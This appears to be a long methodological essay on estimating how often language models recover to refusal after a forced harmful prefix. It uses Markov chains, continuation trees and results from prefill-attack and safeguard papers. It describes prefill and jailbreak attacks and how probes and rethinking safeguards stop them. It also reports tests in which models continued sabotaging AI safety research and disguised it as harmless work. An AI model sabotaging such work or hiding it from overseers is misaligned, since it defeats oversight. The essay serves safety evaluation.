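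These figures are for one prefix. Suppose that a tester samples 100 continuations from each of 50 prefixes and that 10% of the 5,000 recover. If every prefix had the same recovery probability, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) would be 0.4 percentage points. But if the model always recovered from five of the prefixes and never from the rest, sampling more than one continuation per prefix would add no information, and the standard error would be 4.2 points. With real prefixes, it will fall between these two values. So a tester who wants an average over many prefixes should usually add prefixes before adding continuations, and should compute the confidence interval by resampling whole prefixes.

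The tester can also use these samples to estimate the transition probabilities of a reduced chain, by labeling each block as early, deep or wavering and counting how often each state leads to each of the others. In the five-state chain, the chance of moving from deep to wavering was 3%. A tester who saw 12 such moves in 400 deep blocks would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%, even if the blocks were independent. If the chance of completion stayed the same, the recovery probability from deep could be anywhere from 6% to 18%. With 120 moves in 4,000 blocks, that range would narrow to between 9% and 13%.

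### Tracing the likeliest continuations

Sampling is wasteful when the model's probabilities are available, because they already give the likelihood of each next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses these probabilities to build a small tree of continuations. Its program, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has kept *k* tokens. It then repeats this for each extended text, until the continuations are *L* tokens long.

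The program sends all the tokens it drops to an absorbing state, which Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) call "unknown" in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. With this state, every path keeps the probability the model gives it. Scaling up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 would assume that the dropped continuations end in the same way as the ones in the tree.

Here is a tree for a harmful prefix, with invented probabilities. To keep it small, each short phrase stands for one token.

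```
prefix
├─ 0.15  "However,"
│        ├─ 0.60  "I can't help"    refusal
│        ├─ 0.30  "be careful"      still complying
│        └─ 0.10  dropped           unknown
├─ 0.75  "Next,"
│        ├─ 0.70  "you need"        still complying
│        ├─ 0.20  "make sure"       still complying
│        └─ 0.10  dropped           unknown
└─ 0.10  dropped                    unknown
```

To find the probability of refusal, we start at the ends of the branches and work back, which is called backward induction. We give each refusal a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0. The value at any earlier point is the average of the values that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. After "However," it is 0.60, and after "Next," it is 0. At the prefix it is

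0.15 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0 = 9%

This is the equation for *h* from the two-ending chain, applied at every branching point. Because a tree has no loops, we can compute *h* in one pass from the ends to the start, without inverting a matrix.

The 9% is a minimum, because it counts every unknown continuation as a failure to refuse. If we count them all as refusals instead, the value is 0.70 after "However," and 0.10 after "Next,", and at the prefix it is

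0.15 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.10 = 28%

So the chance that the model refuses within these two steps is between 9% and 28%. This range assumes that the labels are right but, unlike a confidence interval, does not depend on chance in sampling.

The range covers only two steps. At the end of the tree, 72% of continuations are still complying, and some of them may refuse later. The recovery probability over the whole answer could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 100%. The upper limit can fall below 100% only if some branches have run to completion, and a tree a few tokens deep will seldom contain any.

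### Hidden harm in models that refuse

Kapoor and colleagues use the tree to look for harm instead of refusal, a method they call bounded continuation analysis. They start from a harmful request with no forced prefix, have a judge model label each continuation as harmful or safe, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Their program processes all texts of the same length together, so a tree eight tokens deep takes about eight rounds of computation.

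They tested four open-weight models on the 100 harmful requests in a benchmark called JailbreakBench. Under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most likely token, none of the models produced a harmful answer. The probability of harmful continuations still differed widely:

| Model | Harmful answers under greedy decoding | Harmful probability in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 |
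| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 |

Mistral would start a harmful answer far more often than the other three models under ordinary sampling. A tester who looked at one greedy answer per request would have rated all four equally safe.

To check the method, Kapoor and colleagues took 30 of the requests, reworded each in 18 ways designed to get around refusals, and sampled 100 answers to each version. A different judge model labeled these answers. The rank correlation between the tree's harmful probability and the share of harmful samples ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the requests in the same order. So the tree is a fairly good guide to which requests are riskier, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether a harmful probability of 0.2 means harm in 20% of answers.

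The trees were also only eight tokens deep, or about six words. At that length, the judge can detect that the model has begun to comply, but not whether it will finish the answer. The harmful probability is therefore closer to the chance of starting a harmful answer than to the chance of completing one. If a model starts one 21% of the time and recovers from 20% of those, it will complete one about 17% of the time. An estimate of recovery has to supply the 20% figure.

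### Why the tree can miss rare refusals

Kapoor and colleagues set α to 0.99, *k* to 2 and *L* to 8, so a tree has at most 2^8 = 256 end points. If the program reaches the 99% threshold at every step, the tree covers at least 0.99^8, or about 92%, of the probability.

This guarantee can fail because the tree follows only two tokens at each step. If the two most likely tokens held 80% of the probability at each step, the tree would cover only 0.80^8 = 17% of the probability after eight steps. This could well happen, because Gross and colleagues found that the Gemma model needed three tokens on average to reach 90%. Anyone who publishes a result from such a tree should state the unknown probability with it.

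The problem is worse for recovery because the program drops unlikely tokens first, and a model that is already complying gives refusals a low probability. If "Next," has a probability of 99.5% and "However," has 0.4%, a 99% threshold keeps only "Next,", and the minimum for the recovery probability is zero. Even when the guarantee holds, the unknown part can reach 8% over eight tokens, about twenty times a recovery probability of 0.4%.

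A higher threshold with more branches would help, but the tree grows quickly. It can have 6,561 end points after eight tokens with three branches per step, and about 10^15 after 50 tokens with two.

Combining the two methods may work better. The tester samples long answers in the ordinary way, stops at chosen points such as the ends of sentences, and builds a short tree at each point. The tester can set the program to keep likely openings of a refusal, such as "However" and "I can't", whatever their rank. Each tree then gives lower and upper limits on the recovery hazard at that point, even if none of the sampled answers refused there.

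### Refusal after long forced prefixes

The most extensive measurements of refusal at different depths come from Zhang and colleagues, who developed the safeguard Any-Depth Alignment. They began each tested model's response with the opening of a harmful answer written by their GPT model, let the tested model write 50 more tokens, and counted a refusal if those tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

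With no forced text, the models refused almost every request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After 25 forced tokens, ordinary models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, refused less than 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 forced tokens.

The most detailed results are for Google's Gemma 2 9B after 500 forced tokens, on four sets of harmful requests. The table compares the ordinary model, a version trained to refuse partway through a harmful answer (often called deep alignment), and the ordinary model with each of two safeguards.

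| Requests | Ordinary model | Deep alignment | Rethinking | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

Both safeguards use the assistant header, a short string of special tokens that normally marks the start of the model's turn. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to refuse right after this header. The rethinking safeguard pauses the answer at regular intervals, inserts the header into a copy of the answer and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If a refusal appears, the user receives it and the answer stops. Otherwise the program discards the copy and the answer continues.

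The probe safeguard also inserts the header, but then runs a simple classifier on the model's hidden state at that token (a list of numbers inside the network) instead of having the model write anything. If the classifier detects harm, the safeguard stops the answer.

Only the first two columns measure recovery by the model itself. Rethinking changes the text the model continues from, and the probe stops the answer from outside. The high rates in the last two columns are therefore evidence about those safeguards, and don't mean the model would have turned back without them.

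Deep alignment greatly raised the refusal rate, but the improvement was fragile. After only 50 steps of further training on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, the deeply aligned Gemma's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The refusal rate is therefore worth measuring again even after harmless fine-tuning.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

The probe's success suggests that a model can continue a harmful answer even when its hidden states indicate that the answer is harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on hidden states taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless conversations. Probes that read the inserted header classified more than 99.5% of held-out conversations correctly. Probes that read the last ordinary token were consistently less accurate, and harmful and harmless text became harder to tell apart at that token as the answer grew.

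According to the paper's appendix, a jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful training examples and the forced prefixes in the main test, so a probe could score well on that test partly by recognizing the GPT model's style. But style alone can't easily explain the results, because the probe also worked when adversarial prompts led Gemma to write the harmful text itself. Averaged over four kinds of attack on AdvBench requests, the probe cut the attackers' success rate from 76.5% to 2.0%.

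Two papers from 2026 support this view. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* finds that a model complying after a forced prefix represents the request as harmful just as strongly as when it refuses. When the researchers prevented the early part of the answer from drawing on the forced text, the refusal rate rose by 21 percentage points. A model without safety training depended on the forced text in a similar way, so the prefix seems to work through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, not by switching off a safety mechanism. *J-Anchor* reports that refusal signals inside four models weakened as the forced text went on, while harmfulness signals stayed detectable.

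A harm detector's output can't be used as an estimate of the probability of recovery. The probe flagged nearly all of the harmful prefixes from which the ordinary Gemma refused at most 1.3% of the time. Someone could train a probe to predict recovery instead, but would need to check its predictions against sampled answers.

False refusals matter too, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect recovery rate. On seven ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as math and coding, the probe wrongly flagged between 0% and 1.8% of Gemma's answers. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probe flagged 0.4% and rethinking flagged 6.2%. These figures count only the safeguards' own flags, not Gemma's refusals, and Gemma refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests without any safeguard. Deep alignment left Gemma's refusal rate about the same, at 12.8%, although Zhang and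 colleagues report that it often caused many more false refusals elsewhere.

### From a 50-token rate to a hazard

The rates in the table cover only the next 50 tokens, but the recovery probability covers the rest of the answer. If the hazard is constant and no answer ends within the 50 tokens, a refusal rate of *r* corresponds to a hazard per token of

1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/50)

For the ordinary Gemma's 0.4% on AdvBench, this is 0.008% per token. For the deeply aligned version's 58.1%, it is 1.7%.

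These hazards may not hold for the rest of the answer. After a 500-token prefix, the GPT model's full answers continued for about 3,000 more tokens on average. The next table shows the results if the hazard stays constant and if no more refusals occur after the first 50 tokens.

| Refusal within 50 tokens | Within 3,000 tokens, constant hazard | Within 3,000 tokens, no later refusals |
|---|---|---|
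| 0.4% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 58.1% | almost 100% | 58.1% |

The measurements fit both columns. The 58.1% could mean that the model has about a 58% chance of refusing each request, or that it always refuses 58% of the requests and never refuses the others. In the first case, many of the remaining answers would probably recover later, and in the second, none would. Sampling each prefix many times would help tell these cases apart. Letting the answers run longer would show directly whether more of them return to refusal.

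The 0.4% is also very uncertain. AdvBench has 520 requests, so if Zhang and colleagues used all of them, the figure comes from two refusals. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. If the hazard is constant, the chance of refusal within 3,000 tokens could be anywhere from 3% to 57%, and this range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the hazard stays constant. Similarly, no refusals in JailbreakBench's 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

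With so few refusals, labeling errors can dominate the result. One of the two might actually be a harmful answer that contains "I cannot", perhaps in a scam letter, which would halve the true count. The count would double if the model had also returned to refusal in two other answers without using a stock phrase. When there are only a handful of apparent refusals, a tester should read all of them and a random sample of the apparent failures.

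I think these results show that refusal becomes much rarer after a short forced prefix, but they are too limited to estimate the probability of recovery over a whole answer.

### Measurements on newer models

The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Developers and government testers have since started newer models partway through bad behavior, but most of these tests don't measure whether the model returns to refusal.

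*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one such test. The researchers had a separate model generate realistic attempts to sabotage AI safety research, including its reasoning and actions. They cut these off at various points and presented them to four Claude models as the models' own earlier work. They then checked whether each model would point out and correct the problem or actively continue the sabotage.

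| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

These rates are much lower than those at which older models continued harmful answers, but the two tests differ in almost every way. A sabotage attempt involves a series of actions, with new information between them, which may give a model more natural places to stop. The models could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would. A model could drop the sabotage without reporting or correcting it, so 7% active continuation does not mean 93% recovery.

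The test also showed that a judge who reads only a model's output could mistake continued sabotage for recovery. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5% to 8%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures full-turn prefill susceptibility. An investigator model inserts complete harmful turns into a conversation as if the tested model had written them, and a judge scores how badly the tested model behaves afterward. Newer models don't always do better on this measure. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic had reported a minor regression in prefill susceptibility from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

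The scores are averages on a scale of up to 10, not probabilities, and Anthropic recommends using them mainly to compare models. A complete inserted turn is also easier to resist than an unfinished one, because the model starts its next answer with a new assistant header, where refusal training has the most effect. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method as a defense, adding an extra assistant turn after the harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from between 0% and 15% at large depths to at least 90%. A good score for full turns therefore doesn't show that a model would recover in the middle of an answer.

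### Who can still force a prefix

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended that developers write the opening of Claude's answers to skip preambles and enforce output formats. According to the Anthropic system card, outside users now generally can't have Claude complete an unfinished answer on Opus 4.6 or any newer model. A prefilled answer can also produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

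This blocks the simplest way for a user to force a harmful prefix on these models, but it also stops outside testers from repeating the experiments of Zhang and colleagues on them. The same release notes list temperature and the other sampling settings among the options that can produce errors on Haiku 5.5, so outside testers may not be able to change those either. They can still collect prefixes that the model generates itself, if these are not too rare. Anthropic can run the full experiment internally because its investigator models can already insert unfinished turns.

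Anyone who runs an open-weight model can force any prefix, so a provider's restrictions can't remove, for these models, the risk that the older measurements describe. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat those measurements with more samples, longer continuations and a better refusal rule.

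## Testing whether the reduced chain can be trusted

A tester can measure every entry in a reduced chain's table accurately and still get the wrong recovery probability if prefixes in the same state behave differently from one another. Testers can check for such differences and change the chain to allow for them.

### When prefixes can share a state

A grouping of prefixes is lumpable if all prefixes in the same group have the same chance of moving to any given other group. The five-state chain meets this condition only if every deep prefix has exactly a 3% chance of wavering within the next 25 tokens and a 12% chance of completion. The prefixes can differ in any other way.

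Kemeny and Snell proved, in the version given by *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), that the grouped process is a Markov chain for every starting mix of prefixes if and only if the grouping is lumpable. If it isn't, history matters for at least some starting mixes.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates the condition with a textbook example, the weather in the Land of Oz. The probability that tomorrow is nice is 1/4 whether today is rainy or snowy, so we can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" and still have a Markov chain. But we can't merge rainy days with nice days, because the probability of snow the next day is 1/4 after a rainy day and 1/2 after a nice day.

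Checking every possible grouping of states to find a lumpable one is impractical. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) points out that the number of groupings becomes very large even for chains of moderate size. A chain with ten states has 115,975 possible groupings. For a language model, we should expect any usable grouping to be only approximately lumpable.

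A tester can use resampling to measure how much the prefixes in a group differ in their chance of refusal. For example, the tester could take 100 wavering prefixes, sample 50 one-block continuations of each, and compute the share that refuse for each prefix. If every prefix had a 40% chance of refusal, these shares would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from sampling alone. A standard deviation of 20 points would mean that the prefixes differ.

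Such differences don't always cause large errors. Suppose half of deep answers have a 6% chance of wavering in each block, the other half never waver, and no answer moves between the two groups. The average chance is still 3%. The true recovery probability from deep is then the average of 20% and 0%, which is 10%, and the five-state chain gives 11%. The error is small because most answers end before the difference has much time to build up.

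### When prompts differ

The error can be much larger when answers get many chances to recover. Suppose a tester has one harmful prefix for each of many prompts. For half the prompts, the model has a 10% chance of recovering in every block, and for the other half it never recovers. We ignore completion.

In the first block, 5% of answers recover. A tester who puts all the answers in one state would predict that the share recovering within 20 blocks is

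1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The true share is

0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20) = 44%

The cause is selection, as with the hesitant and committed answers. More data won't fix this, because the 5% is already correct. I expect this to be the most common failure in practice, because testers usually pool many prompts to get enough recoveries to count. If each prompt has its own constant hazard, extrapolating from the pooled first-block rate never underestimates recovery, and it overestimates recovery whenever the hazards differ between prompts.

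### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

In a Markov chain, the table of transition probabilities over *n* steps equals the one-step table raised to the power *n*. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test checks this by measuring directly where answers are after *n* blocks and comparing the result with the prediction from the one-block table.

The next table applies the test to the example with two kinds of prompt. The last column gives the number of answers, each to a different prompt, needed for the expected gap between prediction and measurement to equal its 95% margin of error.

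| Blocks | Predicted to be unrecovered | Actually unrecovered | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.25% | 90.5% | about 53,000 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 67.4% | about 1,100 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 56.1% | about 240 |

The two-step version is the easiest to run, but it would almost certainly miss a problem that changes the final estimate by 20 percentage points. The tester should compare predictions with measurements over the full length of the answers that matter.

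*Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) says that researchers usually apply the test to the probability of staying in a state. It calls this a particularly hard test because the data must include many entries and exits. A language model that seldom returns to refusal produces few exits, so a chain may pass only because the data are too few to reveal its errors.

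*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) ran the test on language models after sorting their runs into a few latent regimes. In reasoning models, the squared one-step table matched the measured two-step table more closely than it did in shuffled copies of the same sequences. In a large majority of runs, a chain that depends on one previous regime also scored better on a statistical criterion than a chain that depends on two.

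These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for predictions over a whole answer. A long shuffled sequence is a trivial Markov chain, because the next regime barely depends on the present one, so the shuffled copies fail the test only through sampling noise. Doing better than the shuffled copies doesn't rule out memory that builds up over many steps. The criterion also penalizes models for having more parameters, so it can favor the simpler chain when there is too little data to detect memory.

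### Lessons from molecular simulation

Chemists have used reduced chains for more than two decades. Their Markov state models group the possible shapes of a molecule into states and count transitions between states over a fixed interval, called the lag time. The full simulation is a Markov chain, as text generation is when each state is the whole prefix, but grouping usually breaks the Markov property. Chemists also compute the committor, the probability that a molecule reaches one state before another, which is closely analogous to the recovery probability.

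Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026), in *Markov state models revisited*, illustrate the problem using a particle on a row of eight positions. At each step, the particle moves left, moves right or stays put, each with probability 1/3. If a move would take it off the row, it stays put. They group the positions into four pairs and calculate the transition probabilities between pairs exactly, so there is no sampling error.

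Their results imply that the particle takes 60 steps on average to get from position 2 to the last pair, but the grouped chain gives 36. The error is much smaller for the committor, which is the chance of reaching the last pair before the first. Averaged over the two positions in the second pair, the committor is 30%, and the grouped chain gives 33%. The errors arise because a particle that has just entered a pair from the left is in the pair's left-hand position, so it is more likely to go back than the grouped chain assumes. A reduced chain for a language model could likewise give a roughly correct chance that an answer returns to refusal but a very inaccurate estimate of how long that takes.

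The usual remedy is a longer lag time, which lets the effect of where the molecule started within a state fade. Aristoff and colleagues explain that the lag has to be much longer than this fading takes but much shorter than the molecule's stay in the state, and that there may be no such lag. For a language model, longer blocks might remove the effect of an answer's position in a sentence, but they can't remove differences among prompts, because the prompt keeps affecting the answer throughout. With blocks ten times as long, the reduced chain in the example with two kinds of prompt still predicts 55% recovery instead of 44%.

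With long blocks, a visit to the target can also go unrecorded, because a standard transition table records only where the molecule is at the end of each lag. In *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (2026), by Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, Dinner and Weare blame this kind of mistake for much of the inaccuracy of committors computed from Markov state models. Their remedy is to stop each run when it first reaches either target. Someone testing a language model should do the same and record the first ending inside each block.

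Chemists often test a model by checking whether its slowest relaxation times stay constant as the lag changes. Every Markov chain passes this test, but *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) notes that passing doesn't prove a process is Markov. Relaxation times can also be a poor guide to a particular first-passage time. In an example from the roundtable, Rosta and Fadhluddin changed a simulated energy landscape to make the whole system relax 1,308 times faster, but the one transition they were interested in became slightly slower.

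The roundtable's contributors disagree on how to build these models. Bowman uses the relaxation-time check mostly to rule out very bad ones and treats comparison with experiments as the real test. O'Connor and Huang write that grouping creates memory that one generally can't eliminate completely. Zuckerman would abandon the Markov assumption.

### What the chain adds to counting

Zuckerman's proposal is possible because some results don't need the assumption. Aristoff and colleagues show that grouped data can give the correct mean first-passage time for any grouping and any lag, if the data come from runs that start at the chosen source and restart there whenever they reach the target.

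There is a similar result for recovery. If the tester follows every answer from the chosen prefixes to its end, the pooled transition table always reproduces the observed share of recoveries, however bad the grouping is. In the example with two kinds of prompt, suppose that every unrecovered answer stops at a limit of 20 blocks. An answer is in progress for 14.4 blocks on average. In each of those blocks, it has an average chance of 3.05% of recovering and 3.90% of reaching the limit. The matrix calculation gives

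3.05 / (3.05 + 3.90) = 44%

This is correct, but the tester could have found it by counting the recovered answers. So checking that a chain reproduces the data used to build it does not test the chain. Giangreco and Caflisch make a related point in the roundtable, where they call a model built from too little simulation "merely a depiction of the data".

The chain is useful when it provides estimates that simple counts can't. A tester might use it to predict how long answers will go from many short runs, to estimate recovery for a different mix of starting prefixes, or to estimate how much recovery would rise if deep answers wavered more often. All of these uses depend on prefixes in the same state behaving alike.

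### Unsafe answers under repeated sampling

Published data show how much prompts can differ. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers to 1,033 harmful prompts at a temperature of 1, using ordinary safety-trained models and versions trained to backtrack, meaning to discard an unsafe start and begin again. They measured how often a single answer was unsafe and how often at least one of ten answers to the same prompt was unsafe.

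If every prompt had the same unsafe rate, Llama's single-answer rate of 14.4% would give

1 − 0.856^10 = 79%

over ten tries. The observed figure was 66%. The other models show the same pattern.

| Model | Unsafe in one try | Ten tries, if all prompts were alike | Ten tries, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 14.4% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama with backtracking | 2.8% | 25% | 16% |
| Gemma | 25.2% | 95% | over 80% |
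| Gemma with backtracking | 7.6% | 55% | 39% |

With 1,033 prompts, the sampling error on the 66% is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap for Llama. Some prompts must produce unsafe labels much more often than others. Part of that difference could come from the judge, the classifier Llama Guard 2, if it consistently mislabels answers to certain prompts.

Ten tries are not enough to tell how unsafe rates vary among prompts. For Llama with backtracking, both measurements fit a model in which 21% of prompts have a 13% unsafe rate and the rest are always safe. They fit equally well if the rates follow a beta distribution. Over 100 tries, the two-group model predicts that 21% of prompts would produce at least one unsafe answer, while the beta model predicts 39%. If all prompts had the same unsafe rate, the prediction would be 94%.

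This comparison tests for differences among prompts, not for memory within one answer. Each of the ten tries starts again from the prompt, so nothing in one answer can affect the next. To test for memory, a tester could compare wavering answers to the same prompt that came from the early state with those that came from the deep state. If 50% of the first group refuse in the next block and 20% of the second do, the wavering state omits information that matters for predicting refusal.

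A tester can apply the same check to recovery by sampling ten continuations of each harmful prefix and counting the prefixes with at least one recovery. If the count is well below the number expected when every prefix has the same recovery probability, the prefixes differ in that probability.

### Hidden reasoning and the refusal cliff

A reduced chain can also fail because its labels cover only the visible text. Two answers may begin with the same words after different hidden reasoning, so the model's internal state may also differ. The exact chain keeps this difference because its state is the whole prefix, including the hidden reasoning, but a label such as "early" discards most of it.

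Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from the hidden states of reasoning models. They applied it at every token of harmful prompts and the hidden reasoning that followed, giving each token a refusal score between 0 and 1.

In models with poor safety training, the score rose and then stayed high for most of the reasoning, at about the level of well-trained models from the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the visible answer, a drop Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Models with good safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose.

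The reasoning closes with a fixed template, so the last few tokens are nearly the same for every request. The refusal score dropped there on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. A chain whose state was only the latest text would treat the harmful and harmless requests as identical at that point. A chain fitted only to the middle of the reasoning would wrongly predict that a high refusal score stays high.

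The cliff seems to depend on the preceding reasoning. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. They also traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. This is better evidence than the scores alone because it shows that changing the mechanism changes the model's behavior.

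I would be more cautious about calling the high score an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals from AdvBench and ordinary answers from a general chat dataset, so it could separate the two by recognizing harmful subjects. The high score may mean only that the model has recognized the request as harmful, which the probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* could also detect in models that went on complying. The drop at the end would still matter, but it might not mean that the model had stopped intending to refuse.

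A reduced chain should have a separate state for the boundary between reasoning and answer, with the chance of refusal measured directly at that boundary.

### Adding depth, prompt type or time to the state

The simplest fix is to include in the state whatever affects the outcome. If the tester in the earlier example could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, separate chains for each would give 88% and 0%, which average to the correct 44%. Depth can be included the same way, for example with separate rows for answers shorter and longer than 100 tokens.

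Splitting the states requires more data. With four ranges of depth and five types of prompt, the three transient states become 60. In an earlier example, 4,000 deep blocks contained 120 moves to wavering. Dividing these evenly among the 20 new deep states leaves each with 200 blocks and six moves, and the 95% confidence interval for the 3% chance of moving to wavering widens to between 1.1% and 6.4%. The prompt types also have to differ in how often the model recovers. Sorting prompts into "weapons" and "fraud" won't help if the model recovers from half of the prompts in each category.

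A semi-Markov model lets the chance of leaving a state depend on how long the process has been there. Alaa and van der Schaar use one for hospital patients because studies of kidney transplants, HIV and lung disease had found that time in a state affects the chance of leaving it. The patients' states are hidden, so fitting the model requires an integral that is impractical to solve exactly. They approximate it by simulating possible histories backward from each patient's known outcome. A tester whose judge labels every block can instead count transitions separately for each length of stay, although this again leaves less data for each estimate.

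A semi-Markov model can fit the average well and still be wrong about the cause. In the example with two kinds of prompt, the pooled hazard falls from 5% in the first block to 1.2% in the twentieth. A semi-Markov model with this falling hazard gives the correct 44% chance of recovery within twenty blocks. But it treats all prompts as alike, so it predicts at least one recovery in ten tries for 99.7% of them. The true figure is 50%, because the language model never recovers on half of the prompts.

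### Learning states from activations

A tester with access to the model's hidden states can use them to group prefixes. Ideally, each group would contain prefixes with the same recovery probability. The tester doesn't yet know that probability, but could train a predictor on sampled outcomes and group prefixes by its output. Chemists similarly use the committor to describe how far a molecule has progressed, and Dinner and Weare report in the roundtable that their methods can estimate committors to within 10% of reference values.

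Learned states can mislead too. Voelz warns that automatic methods can mistake a single unusual simulation for an important slow process. O'Connor and Huang found that models whose slowest timescale was at least ten times that of a conventional model were frequently overfitted. The equivalent for a language model might be a state that contains only one strange answer. Learning states also requires access to the model's internals, and the tester may have to repeat the training whenever the model changes.

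### Using ranges instead of exact chances

An interval-valued (or imprecise) Markov chain replaces each transition probability with a range. We can then calculate the lowest and highest recovery probabilities those ranges allow.

Suppose that the recovery hazard is somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.01 per token, and ignore completion. Over 200 tokens, the lowest and highest chances of recovery are

1 − 0.9995^200 = 10%

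1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

The hazard may change at every token and depend on anything earlier in the text, as long as it stays within the range.

This also holds for chains with several states. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) proves that the upper and lower limits on the probability of ever reaching a target are the same whether the process is an ordinary Markov chain or depends on its whole history. The prefixes in a group therefore don't have to behave identically, as long as each one's transition probabilities fall within the group's ranges. The theorem assumes that the probabilities in each row of the transition matrix can vary independently of those in the other rows.

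*Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (Termine, Antonucci and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for finding lower and upper limits on the probability of recovery within a fixed number of steps. It works backward from the last step, each time choosing the least favorable probabilities for the lower limit and the most favorable for the upper limit. For eventual recovery, *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that alternates between solving the ordinary equations and choosing the most extreme table for that solution. In experiments, this method needed far fewer rounds than the theoretical maximum.

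In the five-state chain, suppose the chance of moving from deep to wavering is between 1% and 6%, and the chance of refusing from wavering is between 20% and 60%. Any increase in the first lowers the chance of staying deep by the same amount, and any increase in the second lowers the chance of returning from wavering to deep by the same amount. The other transition probabilities stay the same.

| Starting state | Lowest recovery probability | Original chain | Highest recovery probability |
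|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 27% | 38% | 53% |
| Deep | 2% | 11% | 27% |

This method gives a wide range of estimates. The extremes may be unrealistic, because the calculation can combine the least favorable row for deep answers with the least favorable row for wavering ones, even if no real prompt has both.

The ranges have to cover every prefix the model can reach, not just the average. In the example with two kinds of prompt, a tester might find that the average first-block rate is between 4% and 6%. That range gives 56% to 71% recovery over 20 blocks, which misses the true 44%. A range that covers both kinds of prompt, 0% to 10%, gives 0% to 88% recovery, which includes the true value but is too wide to be of much use. Resampling individual prefixes can help set the ranges, but it can't rule out rare prefixes that fall outside them.

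### Testing on new prompts, depths and models

The best check is to predict recovery in cases not used to build the chain, then compare the predictions with direct samples of those cases. Direct sampling is easier for language models than for molecules because a tester can usually run an answer to its end.

The tester should divide the data by prompt before fitting anything. If answers to the same prompt are in both the fitting set and the test set, the chain may look accurate only because it was fitted to that prompt. Voelz recommends separate test data especially when researchers compare many versions of a model, since one version can score best by chance. A tester who tries 50 groupings therefore needs a final set of prompts that had no influence on the choice.

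A chain fitted to short runs should predict recovery in long ones. In the example with two kinds of prompt, the pooled hazard over the first five blocks is 4.5%, which predicts 60% recovery within 20 blocks. Running 100 new prompts for the full 20 blocks would show about 44% recovery, with a standard error of 5 points, so the chain's failure would probably be obvious. The tester should also start some runs from deeper prefixes, because an answer that is already 500 tokens long may behave differently from one that has just started.

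A table estimated from one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Even brief training on harmless instructions can make a model much less likely to recover, as it did for the deeply aligned Gemma. After each update, the tester could sample one full continuation from each of 300 prefixes. If the recovery probability is about 40%, this gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the measured recovery rate is well outside the range predicted from the old table, the table no longer fits.

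## Judging training methods and run-time safeguards

Some safeguards make a model more likely to return to refusal after it starts a harmful answer, some stop the answer from outside the model, and some erase text the model has already written. Each kind of safeguard changes particular transitions in a reduced chain, so we can derive the chain's predictions and compare them with researchers' measurements.

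### Why models seldom recover

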